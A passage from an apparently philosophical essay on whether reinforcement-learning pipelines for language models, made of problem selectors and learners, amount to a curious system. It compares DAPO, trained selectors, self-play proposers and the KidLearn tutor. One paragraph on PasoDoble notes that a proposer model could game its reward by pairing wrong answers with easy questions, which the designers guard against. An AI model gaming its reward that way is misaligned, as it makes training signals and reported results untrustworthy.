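Groups are a better precedent for a state that belongs to a whole and to none of its parts. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can hold attitudes that its members don't. Suppose three librarians will buy a book only if readers want it, the budget covers it and the shelf has room. Each librarian doubts a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so each privately thinks the library shouldn't buy the book.

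| | Readers want it | The budget covers it | There is room | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First librarian | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second librarian | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third librarian | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each point and then draws the conclusion, it decides to buy the book, although every member thinks it shouldn't. If it votes only on the purchase, it rejects the book, even though each reason for buying it has majority support. A group that wants to be consistent can't always adopt the majority view on every question. It needs another procedure, which can produce a view that no member holds.

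So there is no objection in principle to a pipeline having a state that neither of its parts has. But List and Pettit don't treat every collection of people as an agent. In their account, an agent has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. A pipeline arguably has simple versions of all three. Pass rates represent the learner's current ability, the ranking of scores places some problems above others, and the selector acts on that ranking.

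The pipeline does worse on consistency. A committee that acts as one agent should notice when a decision conflicts with what it has already accepted. Foster's filter can't detect that it keeps choosing a problem on which the learner makes no progress. A selector that measured progress would drop the problem. Whether a pipeline meets this condition therefore depends on its design, and meeting it would also make the pipeline more like Sony's robot.

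Experiments can also test whether a group remembers or learns as a unit. In *The psychology of memory, extended cognition, and socially distributed remembering*, Sutton, Harris and colleagues (2010) study people who recall things together and look for the conditions under which memory emerges in the group. Researchers could study pipelines in a similar way, looking for patterns of learning that appear only when a particular selector and learner have developed together. If a learner did no better with its own selector than with a copy of that selector trained alongside a different learner, that would count against the pair having become one system.

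Groups can also inquire. Joshua Habgood-Coote describes group inquiry as collective action aimed at answering a question, with the labour divided among the members. In a large investigation, one person may collect samples and another may analyse them, and neither needs to work on the whole question. Their work is connected because their smaller questions contribute to a larger one. Having one part pick problems and another solve them therefore does not in itself prevent the two from inquiring together.

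Ana and Ben could easily become such a group. If they wanted to find out why the town's river had changed course, Ana might choose which records to check, and Ben might read them and report back. She would use his findings to decide what to ask next, and both would be working toward the same answer. In the paid arrangement, Ana uses only Ben's marks and learns nothing about the river from his answers. Their work leaves Ben knowing more, but they aren't trying to answer a shared question.

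The basic pipeline is like the paid arrangement. The selector calculates which problems have mixed results, and the learner works out answers to them. Together they serve the engineers' larger question of how to produce a better model, but neither part represents that question. A different design could connect them more closely, for example by using what the learner worked out on one problem to choose the next one. The selector would then respond to the content of the learner's answers as well as to how many were correct.

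## Whether the selector or the learner alone is curious

Nobody needs to look for a state that belongs to the whole pipeline if one of its parts is already curious. The selector is the obvious candidate, and the argument for it is short:

1. Curiosity is what directs a system towards things it can learn from.
2. In a pipeline, only the selector directs training towards problems the learner can learn from.
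3. So the selector is the curious part.

The "it" in the first premise is ambiguous when the selector and the learner are separate. When a rat explores a maze, the rat does both the directing and the learning. If curiosity must direct a system towards what that same system can learn, the selector qualifies only if it also learns something. But a textbook with well-ordered chapters would also count as curious if directing any learner towards anything learnable were enough. How much this ambiguity matters depends on the selector, which can be anything from a one-line rule to a trained network.

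### A rule that drops solved and hopeless problems

*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, has one of the simplest selectors, the same kind of filter as in *Olmo 3*. The learner attempts each question 16 times, and the filter replaces any question on which every attempt gets the same mark. When the developers added this filter to their other improvements, the learner's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 42% to 50%.

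The rule directs the learner less than this result suggests. It acts only after the learner has made its attempts, and a question with uniform marks would have changed nothing. The gain comes from filling the places in the batch that such questions would waste. The update rule already provides much of the direction. Mahrooghi and colleagues show that, for the popular algorithm GRPO, the size of the update from one question is √(p(1 − p)) multiplied by a second factor, which measures how differently the correct and the wrong attempts would change the weights. So even when questions are drawn at random, the learner tends to change most on those it sometimes solves. The second premise, that *only* the selector does this, is therefore too strong.

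The rule also drops hard questions quickly. If the learner has a 2% chance of solving a question, all 16 attempts will fail about 72% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards a narrow range of medium-difficulty questions and may stop the learner from improving at the limits of its ability. The paper's method gives harder questions more attempts.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes a further problem with the hard questions that survive. A correct attempt at a very hard question nearly always has wrong attempts in its group, so the rule hardly affects its influence on the learner. Most wrong attempts are in groups with no correct attempt, and these groups have no influence. The rule replaces them with mixed groups, where wrong attempts do count. The learner therefore gets better at avoiding the wrong answers it happened to give than at repeating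 the rare correct one.

The rule is a very weak candidate for curiosity, and is curious only in the sense that the textbook is. It receives 16 marks but never the question itself, and it keeps no record, so nothing in it changes when the learner improves.

### A selector trained to predict the learner's results

The Goldilocks selector of Mahrooghi and colleagues is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, while the learners they tested have between 1 and 7 billion. It reads a question and estimates the standard deviation of the learner's marks on it, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the learner's success rate on that question. This is 0.5 for a question the learner solves half the time and zero for one it always or never solves.

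The selector ranks eight random candidates at a time, and makes one choice in five at random. After the learner's 16 attempts at a question, the selector is trained to reduce the squared difference between the spread of marks it predicted and the actual spread. It trains on only the 128 most recent questions, because the learner has changed since it attempted the older ones.

Unlike the rule in *DAPO*, this selector can assess questions the learner has never seen. This helps with a collection of more than three million mathematics problems, most of which the learner will never reach. On that collection, all five learners became more accurate than they did with randomly chosen questions. The largest learner reached 52.6%, compared with 48.3% under random selection. The learners also needed between 28% and 64% fewer training steps to match the final accuracy of random selection, although the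 selector used one of the eight processors that were all available to the learner under random selection.

On a smaller set of about 50,000 problems, where each problem comes up more often, a rival method that records results for each problem did better with the largest learner but worse with the other four. All of these tests used mathematics, and they don't show whether such a small selector could keep up with a much larger learner.

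A more obvious design would predict the pass rate and pick questions with a predicted rate near one half. Suppose, though, that ten questions look alike to the selector, and the learner always solves five of them and always fails the other five. The best prediction of the pass rate is 0.5 for each, so all ten look ideal, but none would teach the learner anything. A selector trained on the spread of marks would learn to predict zero. In general,

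average of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m) − v

where m is the mean pass rate of the questions that the selector can't tell apart, and v is the variance of their pass rates. In the example, m is 0.5 and v is 0.25, so the average is zero. When Mahrooghi and colleagues tried a pass-rate selector on the large collection, it did worse than random selection for four of the five learners.

*ThinkPrior* (2026) deals with the same confusion at the start of training, when the learner has no results yet. It roughly estimates difficulty from another model's checked answers and averages the learnability score over the possible pass rates.

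### A policy rewarded for another model's progress

Mixed results are only a sign that there may be something to learn. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) train a selector on learning itself. Their learner is a model with fixed weights that learns *in context*, meaning its predictions improve as observations accumulate in its input. The selector is a policy that decides what to observe next. It gathers evidence instead of assigning practice problems, but the setup separates choosing from learning in the same way.

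One of their tests uses the code-breaking game Mastermind. The policy guesses a hidden row of coloured pegs, and the response gives the number of pegs with the right colour in the right place and the number with the right colour anywhere. The frozen model predicts each response. To reward a guess, the software compares the model's predictions of all later responses with and without the response to that guess in its input. If the model gives a later response a probability of 0.8 with it and 0.4 without it, the reward is log₂(0.8/0.4), or 1 bit. The software adds up these rewards over the rest of the game.

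This works when a result depends on the action and some hidden facts, but not on the current state of the world. In Mastermind, for example, the response depends only on the guess and the code. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in such settings, the reward approaches the true amount of information gained about the hidden facts as the run gets longer.

In most environments, however, one state leads to the next. Seeing that a lamp is on helps predict that it will still be on a second later, so the observation would earn a reward, though the learner may learn nothing about how the lamp works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from a finite number of the frozen model's predictions matches the information gained in every environment, so this sort of error is unavoidable in general.

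They also compared their reward for progress with a reward for surprise. In ordinary Mastermind, where nothing is random, both worked well. They then added a secret "evil" colour, and the game replaced any peg of that colour with a random one before computing the response. The policy rewarded for surprise now did worse than random guessing, while the one rewarded for progress stayed accurate. The same happened when policies had to discover how potions transform stones. In a third test, policies sampled an unknown surface with noisy patches. The policy rewarded for surprise favoured the noisy patches, while the one rewarded for progress did as well as a policy rewarded for the accuracy of its final predictions.

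The frozen model is also a weak point. It learned to predict from randomly chosen actions, so its predictions may get worse once a policy starts choosing actions more cleverly. Its input is limited in length, and it gains less from each new observation as the input fills up. Amayuelas and colleagues treat the study as a step towards their condition that a curious agent acts in order to learn, but they point out that it doesn't address their other condition, that the improvement must last.

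### Whose learning the selector seeks

The main objection to the selector argument is that a selector tries to help something else learn, as a good teacher does. A teacher who assigns fraction problems may not be curious about fractions, because they already understand them. The Goldilocks selector doesn't even understand fractions. It never sees a correct answer in its training and doesn't have to solve any problems, so it doesn't gain what the learner discovers about fractions.

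A defender of the selector can reply that it learns what the learner can and can't do. Mahrooghi and colleagues found that the gap between the selector's predictions and the learner's results shrank during training. Teachers also learn about their pupils, and are often curious about them. Perhaps the selector is curious about the learner rather than about mathematics.

To be curious about the learner, though, the selector would have to choose questions because of what they would reveal about the learner. Suppose the Goldilocks selector can predict almost perfectly that the learner will solve a certain question half the time. It ranks that question first, even though it has little left to find out from it. In the case of the ten questions that look alike, the learner always solves five and always fails five, so one set of attempts at any of them would show which kind it is. A selector that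 was curious about the learner would tend to choose these questions, but the Goldilocks selector passes over them because it expects no variation in the marks. Its advantage over the pass-rate selector seems to come partly from ignoring questions that would reveal a lot about the learner.

The selector's random choices help it learn. Mahrooghi and colleagues explain that without them, the selector gets feedback only on questions it already favours, so it may never correct a rating that is too low. But a random choice isn't a response to ignorance. In their test, accuracy was also almost the same with the random choices (44.6%) as without them (44.3%), a gap no larger than the typical variation between repeated runs.

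Other selectors do explore questions they lack information about. *LEEPS* (2026) explores questions that the learner hasn't tried, or on which all its attempts got the same mark. It ranks highest those similar to questions the learner solves about half the time. This method is better targeted than random exploration, but it still prioritises useful practice.

A clearer case is the scheduler that Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, use to train a language model on ten kinds of text-based task, including twenty questions, Wordle and Battleship. The scheduler decides which kind of task to sample next by computing a priority for each:

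priority = average learning potential so far + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of picks so far, n is the number of picks of that kind, and the learning potential is the spread of the learner's scores divided by their average. Suppose that 60 of the first 100 picks were Wordle, with an average potential of 0.5, and 5 were Battleship, with an average of 0.2. The second term adds 0.39 for Wordle and 1.36 for Battleship, so the priorities are 0.89 and 1.56. The scheduler picks Battleship, despite its lower average potential, because it has picked Battleship far less often.

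This is something like an interest in the learner. It draws the scheduler to tasks on which the learner's performance is uncertain, and it weakens as results come in. It is crude, because the extra term depends on the number of picks and would shrink even if the results gave the scheduler no information. It also serves only to find good training material. A teacher who tests new pupils only to place them in the right class needn't be curious about them, and on Haziza's account the scheduler wouldn't be either, because it seeks the information purely as a means to something else.

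The objection has less force against the policy of Elmoznino and colleagues, because the policy receives the same responses as the frozen model. It can't choose an informative fourth guess unless it somehow keeps track of which codes the first three ruled out. After training, it could even play without the frozen model, which supplied the reward. It would then be more like a player trying to work out the code than a teacher. But this helps the selector argument only by making the selector a learner too, as the stricter reading of the first premise required.

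### The selectors and the three accounts of curiosity

The rule in *DAPO* and the Goldilocks selector only partly fit Haziza's generous version of the desire-to-know account. They respond to a lack of knowledge and help to remove it, but the lack is in the learner, and wanting somebody else to know something is a different desire from wanting to know it oneself. The Mastermind policy fits the account better because it gathers information that it uses itself. It also has no further goal for which it needs the code, because its training rewarded only learning. Its main weakness on this account is that what it finds out lasts for only one game.

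The theory that curiosity has a question as its content is easy to misapply to selectors, because their inputs are often questions. The Goldilocks selector may receive "How many primes are there below 100?", but its state isn't directed at the number of primes. It estimates how much the learner's marks will vary on each question and favours questions with high expected variation, whether or not the amount of variation was in doubt. The rule in *DAPO* doesn't receive the question at all. For the policy, "What is the code?" is a natural description of what its guesses are for, though it may be no more than a description.

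*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* requires a system to have few concepts, but it does require both a signal of ignorance and a reward for learning. The rule in *DAPO* has at most the signal. In the Goldilocks selector, a high predicted spread makes a question something like attractive, but the selector is not rewarded when the learner improves, since its training only corrects its predictions. The policy's training does strengthen the guesses that lead to learning, but the software measures that learning in the frozen model rather than in the policy.

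### The learner as a candidate

The learner presents the opposite difficulty. It attempts the problems and learns from them, but in the basic pipeline it plays no part in choosing them.

As the learner masters a problem, the updates from that problem shrink to nothing, with or without a selector. This resembles a loss of interest, but the size of an update only describes how much training changes the learner and doesn't direct the learner toward anything. A bored pupil and a fascinated one both learn nothing new from an exercise they have mastered, so how much they learn from it can't be what makes one of them interested.

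A pupil who is handed every exercise can still be interested in some of them. They may linger over a geometry problem, keep thinking about it after the lesson, and rush through the fractions. Carruthers suggests in *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* that interest needs only continued attention. Babies in their first months can't fetch things or ask about them, but they look longer at things that help them learn. Carruthers describes this longer looking as the most basic behaviour that curiosity drives. So interest doesn't require a choice of topic, but it does seem to require some control over attention or effort, because a functional state that affected neither wouldn't play the role of interest.

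The learner has a little of this control. Within an attempt, its own output determines which method it tries and how long it reasons. These choices might depend on what it could learn, but the reward for correct answers doesn't encourage this.

A learner has more freedom when it can look things up, as in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a model can consult a textbook while it works on a problem. The researchers expected that it might consult the book less as it became better at solving problems alone. It would do so because the book no longer helped it earn rewards, though from outside this would look like curiosity fading with mastery. They therefore added a bonus for correct solutions that included at least one successful lookup, and reduced the bonus during training. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the model learned anything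 from the book, although a separate adjustment gives less credit to clearly unproductive lookups. A model trained this way seems to look things up because it is rewarded for doing so, rather than out of curiosity.

The title of Tajwar and colleagues' paper attributes curiosity to the learner. Their tasks require the learner to gather information. In twenty questions, for example, it has to decide what to ask. For each task, they sample many games and pair the one that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one. They then change the learner's weights to make the better game more likely. The trained models also do better on kinds of task they haven't practised, so they seem to have learned a general habit of asking informative questions.

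This may be a modest form of curiosity, but it directs only what the learner does within a game. The scheduler picks the kind of task the learner trains on. Training rewarded only winning, but that doesn't rule out curiosity. Evolution presumably favoured curious rats because exploring brought them food and safety, and we still call the rats curious. A better test would be whether the model keeps asking informative questions when they no longer help it win.

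The learner may also carry some information about its own limits. *LEEPS* finds similar questions by comparing the learner's internal states as it reads them, and the learner's success on the nearest ones helps to predict which new questions will produce mixed results. The internal states therefore reflect something about which questions the learner can solve, but in that pipeline the selector, not the learner, uses this information to choose questions.

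Researchers could test whether the learner is curious by letting it choose between a problem it always solves and one it sometimes solves, and rewarding it equally whichever it picked and however well it did. By the standard of Amayuelas and colleagues, the learner has not been shown to be curious until it passes a test of this kind.

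## Whether the whole pipeline is curious

The robot both directs its own practice and learns from it. The pipeline as a whole does the same, although neither the selector nor the learner does both. This suggests an argument, here the *parity argument*, for calling the whole pipeline curious:

1. The curious robot has an interest-like state because of how its estimating, selecting and learning fit together.
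2. Estimating, selecting and learning fit together in the same way in the pipeline.
3. Whether a system has a functional state depends on how its processes fit together, not on where they run.
4. So the pipeline has an interest-like state.

No published work seems to give the parity argument in this form, though roboticists and philosophers have defended claims close to its first and third premises. The argument compares two whole systems and doesn't assume that either already contains a mind, unlike Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, which compares a tool outside the head with a process inside it.

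### What the roboticists claim for the robot

In *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, an early paper on the robot's motivation system, Oudeyer and Kaplan relate the system to emotions and values because it "tags all situations as positive or negative" according to how much progress they promise, and makes the robot act so that it often ends up in positive ones. They also call the system a drive in the same sense as the drives that maintain food or heat, except that it keeps learning progress as high as possible.

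The tags mean little by themselves. The robot carries out whichever candidate action has the largest expected progress, so adding 10 to every value would make every situation positive without changing the robot's choices. The comparison with values therefore has to rest on how the robot uses the numbers. It ranks situations by how much it is learning in them and uses the ranking to decide where to go, which is enough for an interest-like state. The pipeline's learnability score is never negative, but it can still rank problems, so the pipeline loses nothing by having no negative scores.

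The comparison with hunger is less secure. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, report Robert White's objection that, unlike eating, exploration doesn't correct a disturbance in the body. The robot never has enough learning progress, though its interest in a particular activity fades. The 2016 chapter likewise describes an organism that "loses interest" in activities that have become too easy or remain too hard to predict. The first premise is plausible if it concerns an interest in something specific, such as the bitable toy. In the pipeline, the corresponding state would be an interest in a topic such as fractions, which could end while the selector kept looking for other problems.

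### The five roles in the robot and the pipeline

The second premise is true of only some pipelines. The table compares the robot with two pipelines, one whose selector uses p(1 − p) and one whose selector keeps measuring how much the learner has improved.

| Role | Sony's robot | Pipeline using p(1 − p) | Pipeline using measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering ignorance or expected gain | Past errors for each region | Pass rates now | Pass rates now and earlier |
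| Selecting because of it | Action with the largest expected fall in error | Problems with the most mixed results | Problems with the largest recent gains |
| Learning | Predictions improve | Learner's weights change | Learner's weights change |
| Being rewarded by learning | Falling error makes an activity more attractive | No consistent link | Improvement gives a problem priority |
| Losing interest afterwards | Attraction ends when error stops falling | Score falls with mastery but can stay high without learning | Priority ends when improvement stops |

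The clearest mismatch is in the reward for learning. Suppose the learner goes from solving a problem once in eight attempts to solving it four times in eight. The score rises from 0.109 to 0.25, so the selector gives the problem higher priority. If the learner then improves by the same amount again, to seven in eight, the score falls back to 0.109 and the problem loses priority. A selector that measured progress would record a gain of 0.375 both times.

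The coin-flip question showed another mismatch, since its score stays high although there is nothing to learn. Real training problems can behave similarly. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes training examples on which models did not improve. RLVR is reinforcement learning in which a program can check the answers, as in the basic pipeline. Training the models first on the other examples until they stopped improving didn't raise the success rate on the unlearnable ones. If a learner occasionally gets such an example right, a filter based on p(1 − p) may keep selecting it indefinitely.

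A learner can master easy problems before hard ones even when nothing selects its problems, so this order doesn't show that a pipeline selects problems as the robot does. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports training models on mixtures of multiplication problems with different numbers of digits. With no schedule, the models learned the shorter problems first, which then helped them learn the longer ones. Progress was steady when the mixture included a smooth range of lengths. When there were large gaps between the lengths, the models went long periods without improving on the longer problems, and then either suddenly improved or stayed stuck.

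Evidence for selection therefore has to come from the selector's choices. Foster's selector provides such evidence, because its choices moved towards problems with longer solutions.

Good results don't show that all the roles are filled either. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) examines a preset order of problems based on difficulty estimates made before training. As the learner changed, the estimates stopped matching what it could do, but the preset order stayed competitive with other methods. So a schedule can help training without responding to what the learner has just learned.

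Some recent pipelines do use the effects of earlier choices. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), an AI teacher adjusts how large a hint comes with each mathematics problem. In one block of 2,560 problems, the student model failed every attempt at 575 and passed every attempt at 156, so 28.6% of the problems gave it nothing to learn from. The teacher checked the results of its earlier hint increases. After it had raised the hint level from 25 to 45 or 50 on problems that the student always failed, the student solved 55–60% of them at least once the next time, so the teacher raised the hints on such problems again. It reduced the hints slowly on problems that the student solved more than half the time, and faster on those the student always solved.

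This setup is closer to the robot than a fixed filter is, because the teacher's choices depend on what its earlier choices achieved. But a larger hint can make a problem easier even if the student has learned nothing. The teacher has better evidence of learning from 200 separate problems that the student attempts without hints, which it uses to check that the student isn't becoming dependent on hints. If gains on those problems also determined which exercises came next, the setup would resemble the robot much more closely.

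The second premise is therefore false of the basic pipeline, which has no reward for learning and doesn't reliably drop problems once the learner stops improving on them. It is roughly true of a pipeline that measures progress throughout training.

### Predicting the environment or predicting oneself

Even a pipeline that filled all five roles might not predict how its environment responds to its actions, which a curious system must do. Amayuelas and colleagues don't count predictions about the system's own output, because a system can be uncertain about what it will produce for reasons unrelated to what it knows about the world.

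They treat a language model as one part of a larger system that also has a predictor, a lasting store and a rule for choosing actions. Their condition allows the predictor to be anywhere in that system, including in the model's weights or in a set of written hypotheses. This suits the parity argument, because it makes curiosity a property of the whole system. But the condition depends on what counts as the environment, and they don't discuss problem selectors.

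The trained selector of Mahrooghi and colleagues reads a question and predicts how mixed the learner's marks will be. If the boundary encloses only the selector, the learner belongs to its environment. The selector then meets the condition, because it acts by posing a question and predicts the environment's response, which is the marks. If the boundary encloses the whole pipeline, the learner's answers become the pipeline's own output. The selector's calculation and accuracy stay the same, but the system now appears to be predicting itself.

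This creates a problem for calling the pipeline curious. With the narrow boundary, the system predicts its environment but doesn't include the part that learns mathematics. Widening the boundary adds that part, but the system then seems to predict only its own behaviour.

The marks depend on the right answer as well as the learner's answers, though, just as a successful bite depends on both the robot's movement and the toy's position. Suppose the learner gives eight different wrong answers to a question. A measure of how varied the answers are would give the question a high score, but the question's learnability score is zero because none of the answers is correct. If the right answer lies outside the pipeline, the selector is predicting how something outside will respond to what the pipeline does.

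The robot also makes predictions about itself, because its machine metaM predicts how large the errors of another part, M, will be. This doesn't count against the robot, because M predicts what the toys will do. M's nearest counterpart in the pipeline is the learner. When the learner answers "391" to the question "What is 17 × 23?", its answer works as a prediction of what the checker will accept. The learner's failure rate is then a predictor's error rate, and the selector monitors it much as metaM monitors M's errors. On this reading, the pipeline can meet the condition if what the learner predicts lies outside the pipeline.

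The 2016 chapter by Oudeyer and colleagues gives some support for treating success on problems this way. It covers predictions about how well one's present skills will solve a given problem, as well as predictions about objects, so improving competence can also count as learning progress.

Whether the pipeline meets the condition therefore depends on whether the answer key counts as part of it. If it does, the learner is only predicting another part of the same system, and the pipeline fails the condition. One reason to put the key outside is that people write it before training and nothing the pipeline does changes it. But a basic pipeline can't discover that an answer in the key is wrong, so strictly speaking it explores the key rather than arithmetic. Programming problems provide a clearer outside world, because a computer can run the learner's code and return whatever it produces.

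### KidLearn

The third premise, that it doesn't matter where the parts of a system run, is easy to accept for small changes. If engineers moved the module that assesses the robot's progress to a computer in the next room, connected by radio, the robot would behave as before, and it would be strange to say it had stopped being curious. Oudeyer and colleagues go further in their 2016 chapter. They say that a learner driven by progress need not measure that progress internally, because toys, games or other people can supply the information. But they don't say that a person who supplies it becomes part of the learner's curiosity.

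This question arises in practice with KidLearn, a tutoring program for schoolchildren. In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Clement, Lopes and colleagues (2013) adapted models of curiosity to teaching. They use the standard comparison with a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines. Here the teacher is the gambler, the exercises are the machines, and the child's learning progress is the winnings.

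Children aged seven and eight practise arithmetic on KidLearn by handling money on a screen. They buy one or two objects, or act as the shopkeeper and give change. For each activity, an algorithm called ZPDES looks at the most recent answers, divides them into an earlier and a later half, and calculates:

progress = success rate in the later half − success rate in the earlier half

A child who got one answer in four right and then three in four has made progress of 0.5. A child who always succeeds or always fails has made none. The program then updates the activity's value:

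new value = β × old value + η × progress

The number β sets how much weight an activity's old value has, and η sets the weight of the latest progress. If β is below 1, an activity's value shrinks once the child stops improving. Like the robot, the program usually picks activities with high values but sometimes picks at random. A human expert also specifies which activities may follow which, because an unrestricted search would take too long and jump between very easy and very hard exercises.

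The first large trial involved 400 children in 11 schools. One group didn't use the software. The other children used it for 40 minutes, with exercises chosen by ZPDES, chosen by a second algorithm that had more information about the skills each exercise required, or arranged in a sequence by an expert. The second algorithm had done better in simulations, but ZPDES did better with real children. On the hardest type of exercise, giving change for two objects, children using ZPDES reached an average level of 1.05, compared with 0.14 for the expert's sequence. On the simplest type, buying one object, they reached 2.79, compared with 5.42. ZPDES skipped the harder versions of the simplest type after detecting faster progress on other types, much as the robot leaves a toy when another activity offers more progress.

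*Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 265 children in 24 classes. Each child used one of four versions of a tutoring system in four sessions over two weeks. The exercises came either from ZPDES or from a fixed sequence, and in two of the versions the children could also choose which objects appeared in the exercises, without affecting the difficulty. On a test marked out of 20, the average score rose from 6.74 to 9.38 with ZPDES and from 6.83 to 8.36 with the fixed sequence. Choosing the objects seemed to increase learning with ZPDES and reduce it with the fixed sequence, though this difference only just reached statistical significance.

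The evidence on motivation is weaker. Children who could choose objects reported feeling better during the sessions. But on a questionnaire about motivation, neither the choice nor ZPDES had a statistically significant overall effect. Clément and colleagues acknowledge that the program does not let children decide what to practise, although the theory behind it describes learners who decide for themselves. One reason is that children can misjudge their own progress.

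KidLearn and a child together fill the five roles better than most language-model pipelines do. The child learns, and the program measures the child's progress, selecting an activity more often while the child is improving at it and less often when improvement stops. Anyone who uses the parity argument to call a pipeline curious must therefore accept that KidLearn and the child are also one curious system, or explain why they are not.

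### The program and the child as one system

One response is that the child is already curious, so we need not look for curiosity in the pair. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), a paper on machines that set their own goals and can also learn from teachers, draws on research into how adults teach children. Much of this teaching works by influencing the child's motivation, and the paper says that children must already have developed interests of their own. KidLearn would then be a tool that serves the child's existing interest. A language model in training has shown no comparable interest, so its pipeline could still be curious as a whole.

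ZPDES calculates progress only from right and wrong answers, so it would treat a bored child and a fascinated child alike if they gave the same answers. The Economist's *A sense of curiosity is helpful for artificial intelligence* (2018), however, says that KidLearn "treats each child as its own curious agent" and adapts to the child's curiosity. In the trial by Clément and colleagues, how much children learned with ZPDES was almost unrelated to their reported motivation (correlation 0.07). When children could also choose the objects, the correlation was 0.27, but the difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant.

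A child might answer carefully only because the lesson ends sooner that way. The child improves, and the program keeps selecting exercises by that improvement, but the child isn't curious about the exercises. If the earlier pair failed to be curious only because the child was curious, this pair should be curious. By the same reasoning, a pipeline would stop being curious if its learner became curious. That seems wrong, because the parts would still work together in the same way. The child's curiosity may explain why nobody thinks of calling the pair curious, but it doesn't show that the pair isn't.

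A defender of the parity argument can instead accept that the program and the child form one curious system during each session. This doesn't imply that the pair feels anything or that the child is any less of an individual. The pair might have an interest-like state directed at subtraction while the child is thinking about lunch. This is not contradictory, because groups can hold views that none of their members hold. But on this view, a class of 25 children using KidLearn contains, in addition to the children, 25 short-lived curious systems that each include a copy of the same program.

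Accepting this doesn't make every tutor and student a curious system. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes tutoring models that are rewarded during training when a student learns. The student is another language model with frozen weights, so what it learns doesn't last. A human who later used the finished tutor could learn something lasting, but the tutor would no longer be in training and rewarded for it. KidLearn combines lasting learning with a reward for it, because it updates its values while the child is learning.

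The remaining response is to require more integration between the parts. KidLearn influences only a small part of what a child learns, since the children in the later trial used it for at most two hours in total. The pipeline's selector has much more influence over its learner, because during that stage of training it selects every problem that changes the learner's weights. Requiring that most of a system's learning go through its selector would therefore exclude KidLearn and include the pipeline. But it would also include a child who learned everything from one tutoring program for a year, and many people would still regard the child and the program as two things.

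A stricter requirement is that the parts depend on each other to keep working. The child and the tablet would fail it, because the child can put down the tablet and go on learning. Most pipelines would fail too, because engineers can easily separate the selector from the learner, and often want parts they can reuse. *The Assistance Dilemma* warns that a tutor trained with a single frozen student may fit that student's mistakes too closely, and recommends training with a variety of students. In a pipeline meant to be one curious system, however, such a close fit would be evidence of integration.

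Curiosity can require integration and still be a functional state, because how strongly a system's parts depend on each other is a fact about how they fit together. The third premise can therefore stay as it is, but the second becomes harder to satisfy. A pipeline would need to measure progress as the robot does, and its selector and learner would need to be about as hard to separate as the robot's modules, which share the same records of past errors.

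## Systems in which the selector and the learner overlap

In most pipelines, engineers can remove the problem filter without harming the learner, which makes the two look separate. Other designs join the selector and learner more tightly. In *self-play* training, the selector is a *proposer*, a language model that writes new problems, and the learner is a *solver* that attempts them. They may be two models trained together or one model with two prompts. In some other systems, a single agent picks goals by predicting its own progress, or decides what to do next using notes it keeps on what it has found out.

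### Two models that train against each other

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, start with two copies of one language model and train them for different jobs. In each round of their system, PasoDoble, the proposer reads a passage from a large collection of mathematical texts and writes questions with answers. The solver makes several attempts at each question, earning 1 for an attempt that matches the proposer's answer and 0 for any other. The proposer earns more when the solver struggles:

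difficulty reward = 1.1 − p

where p is the solver's pass rate. A question unlike the proposer's recent ones earns up to 0.2 more. The proposer earns nothing for a question that is too repetitive, or that the solver gets right in a fifth of its attempts or fewer.

The one-fifth rule exists because nobody checks the proposer's answers. Without it, the proposer could earn high rewards by attaching wrong answers to easy questions. But a very hard question with a correct answer produces the same low pass rate, so the rule steers the pair away from both kinds of question.

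The largest solver, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 41.5% on six mathematics benchmarks after a short preparatory stage and 51.2% after training with its proposer. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, ended at 12.1%, barely above the original model's 11.7%.

Unlike the basic pipeline, PasoDoble has a selector that also learns (the proposer), and the pair writes its own problems instead of choosing from a prepared stock. But if the solver's pass rate on some type of question rises from 25% to 75%, the proposer's difficulty reward for such questions falls from 0.85 to 0.35, whereas the robot would favor an activity while it was improving that fast. PasoDoble moves on after mastery, as a curious system would, but only because the solver's success lowers the proposer's reward.

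Zhang and colleagues found that training the two models jointly was essential at every model size. This dependence is some evidence of integration, but pairing a solver with another solver's proposer would be a stronger test.

### One model with two prompts

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weights for the proposer, which writes problems, and the solver, which attempts them. A person supplies only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model writes a problem under one prompt and attempts it several times under another. The arithmetic and algebra problems have no answer key, so the most common answer counts as correct, and each attempt that gives it gets a reward of 1. The proposer gets 1 if some but not all of the attempts agree, and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the proposer also writes five tests. The solver's reward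 is the fraction of tests its program passes, and the proposer gets 1 if the program passes some but not all of them.

The model's first arithmetic problems were like 563 + 247 − 189. After 20 training steps it was writing ones like 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. Its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, from 44% to 60% on linear equations, and from 32% to 39.1% on programming problems. A comparison run that rewarded only the format of the answers reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on equations, so learning to format answers correctly explains part of the gain.

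In the arithmetic runs, the model writes the problems, answers them and in effect marks its own answers. Amayuelas and colleagues require a curious system to predict how something outside it will respond. By that standard, these runs don't qualify, even though the model gets better at arithmetic.

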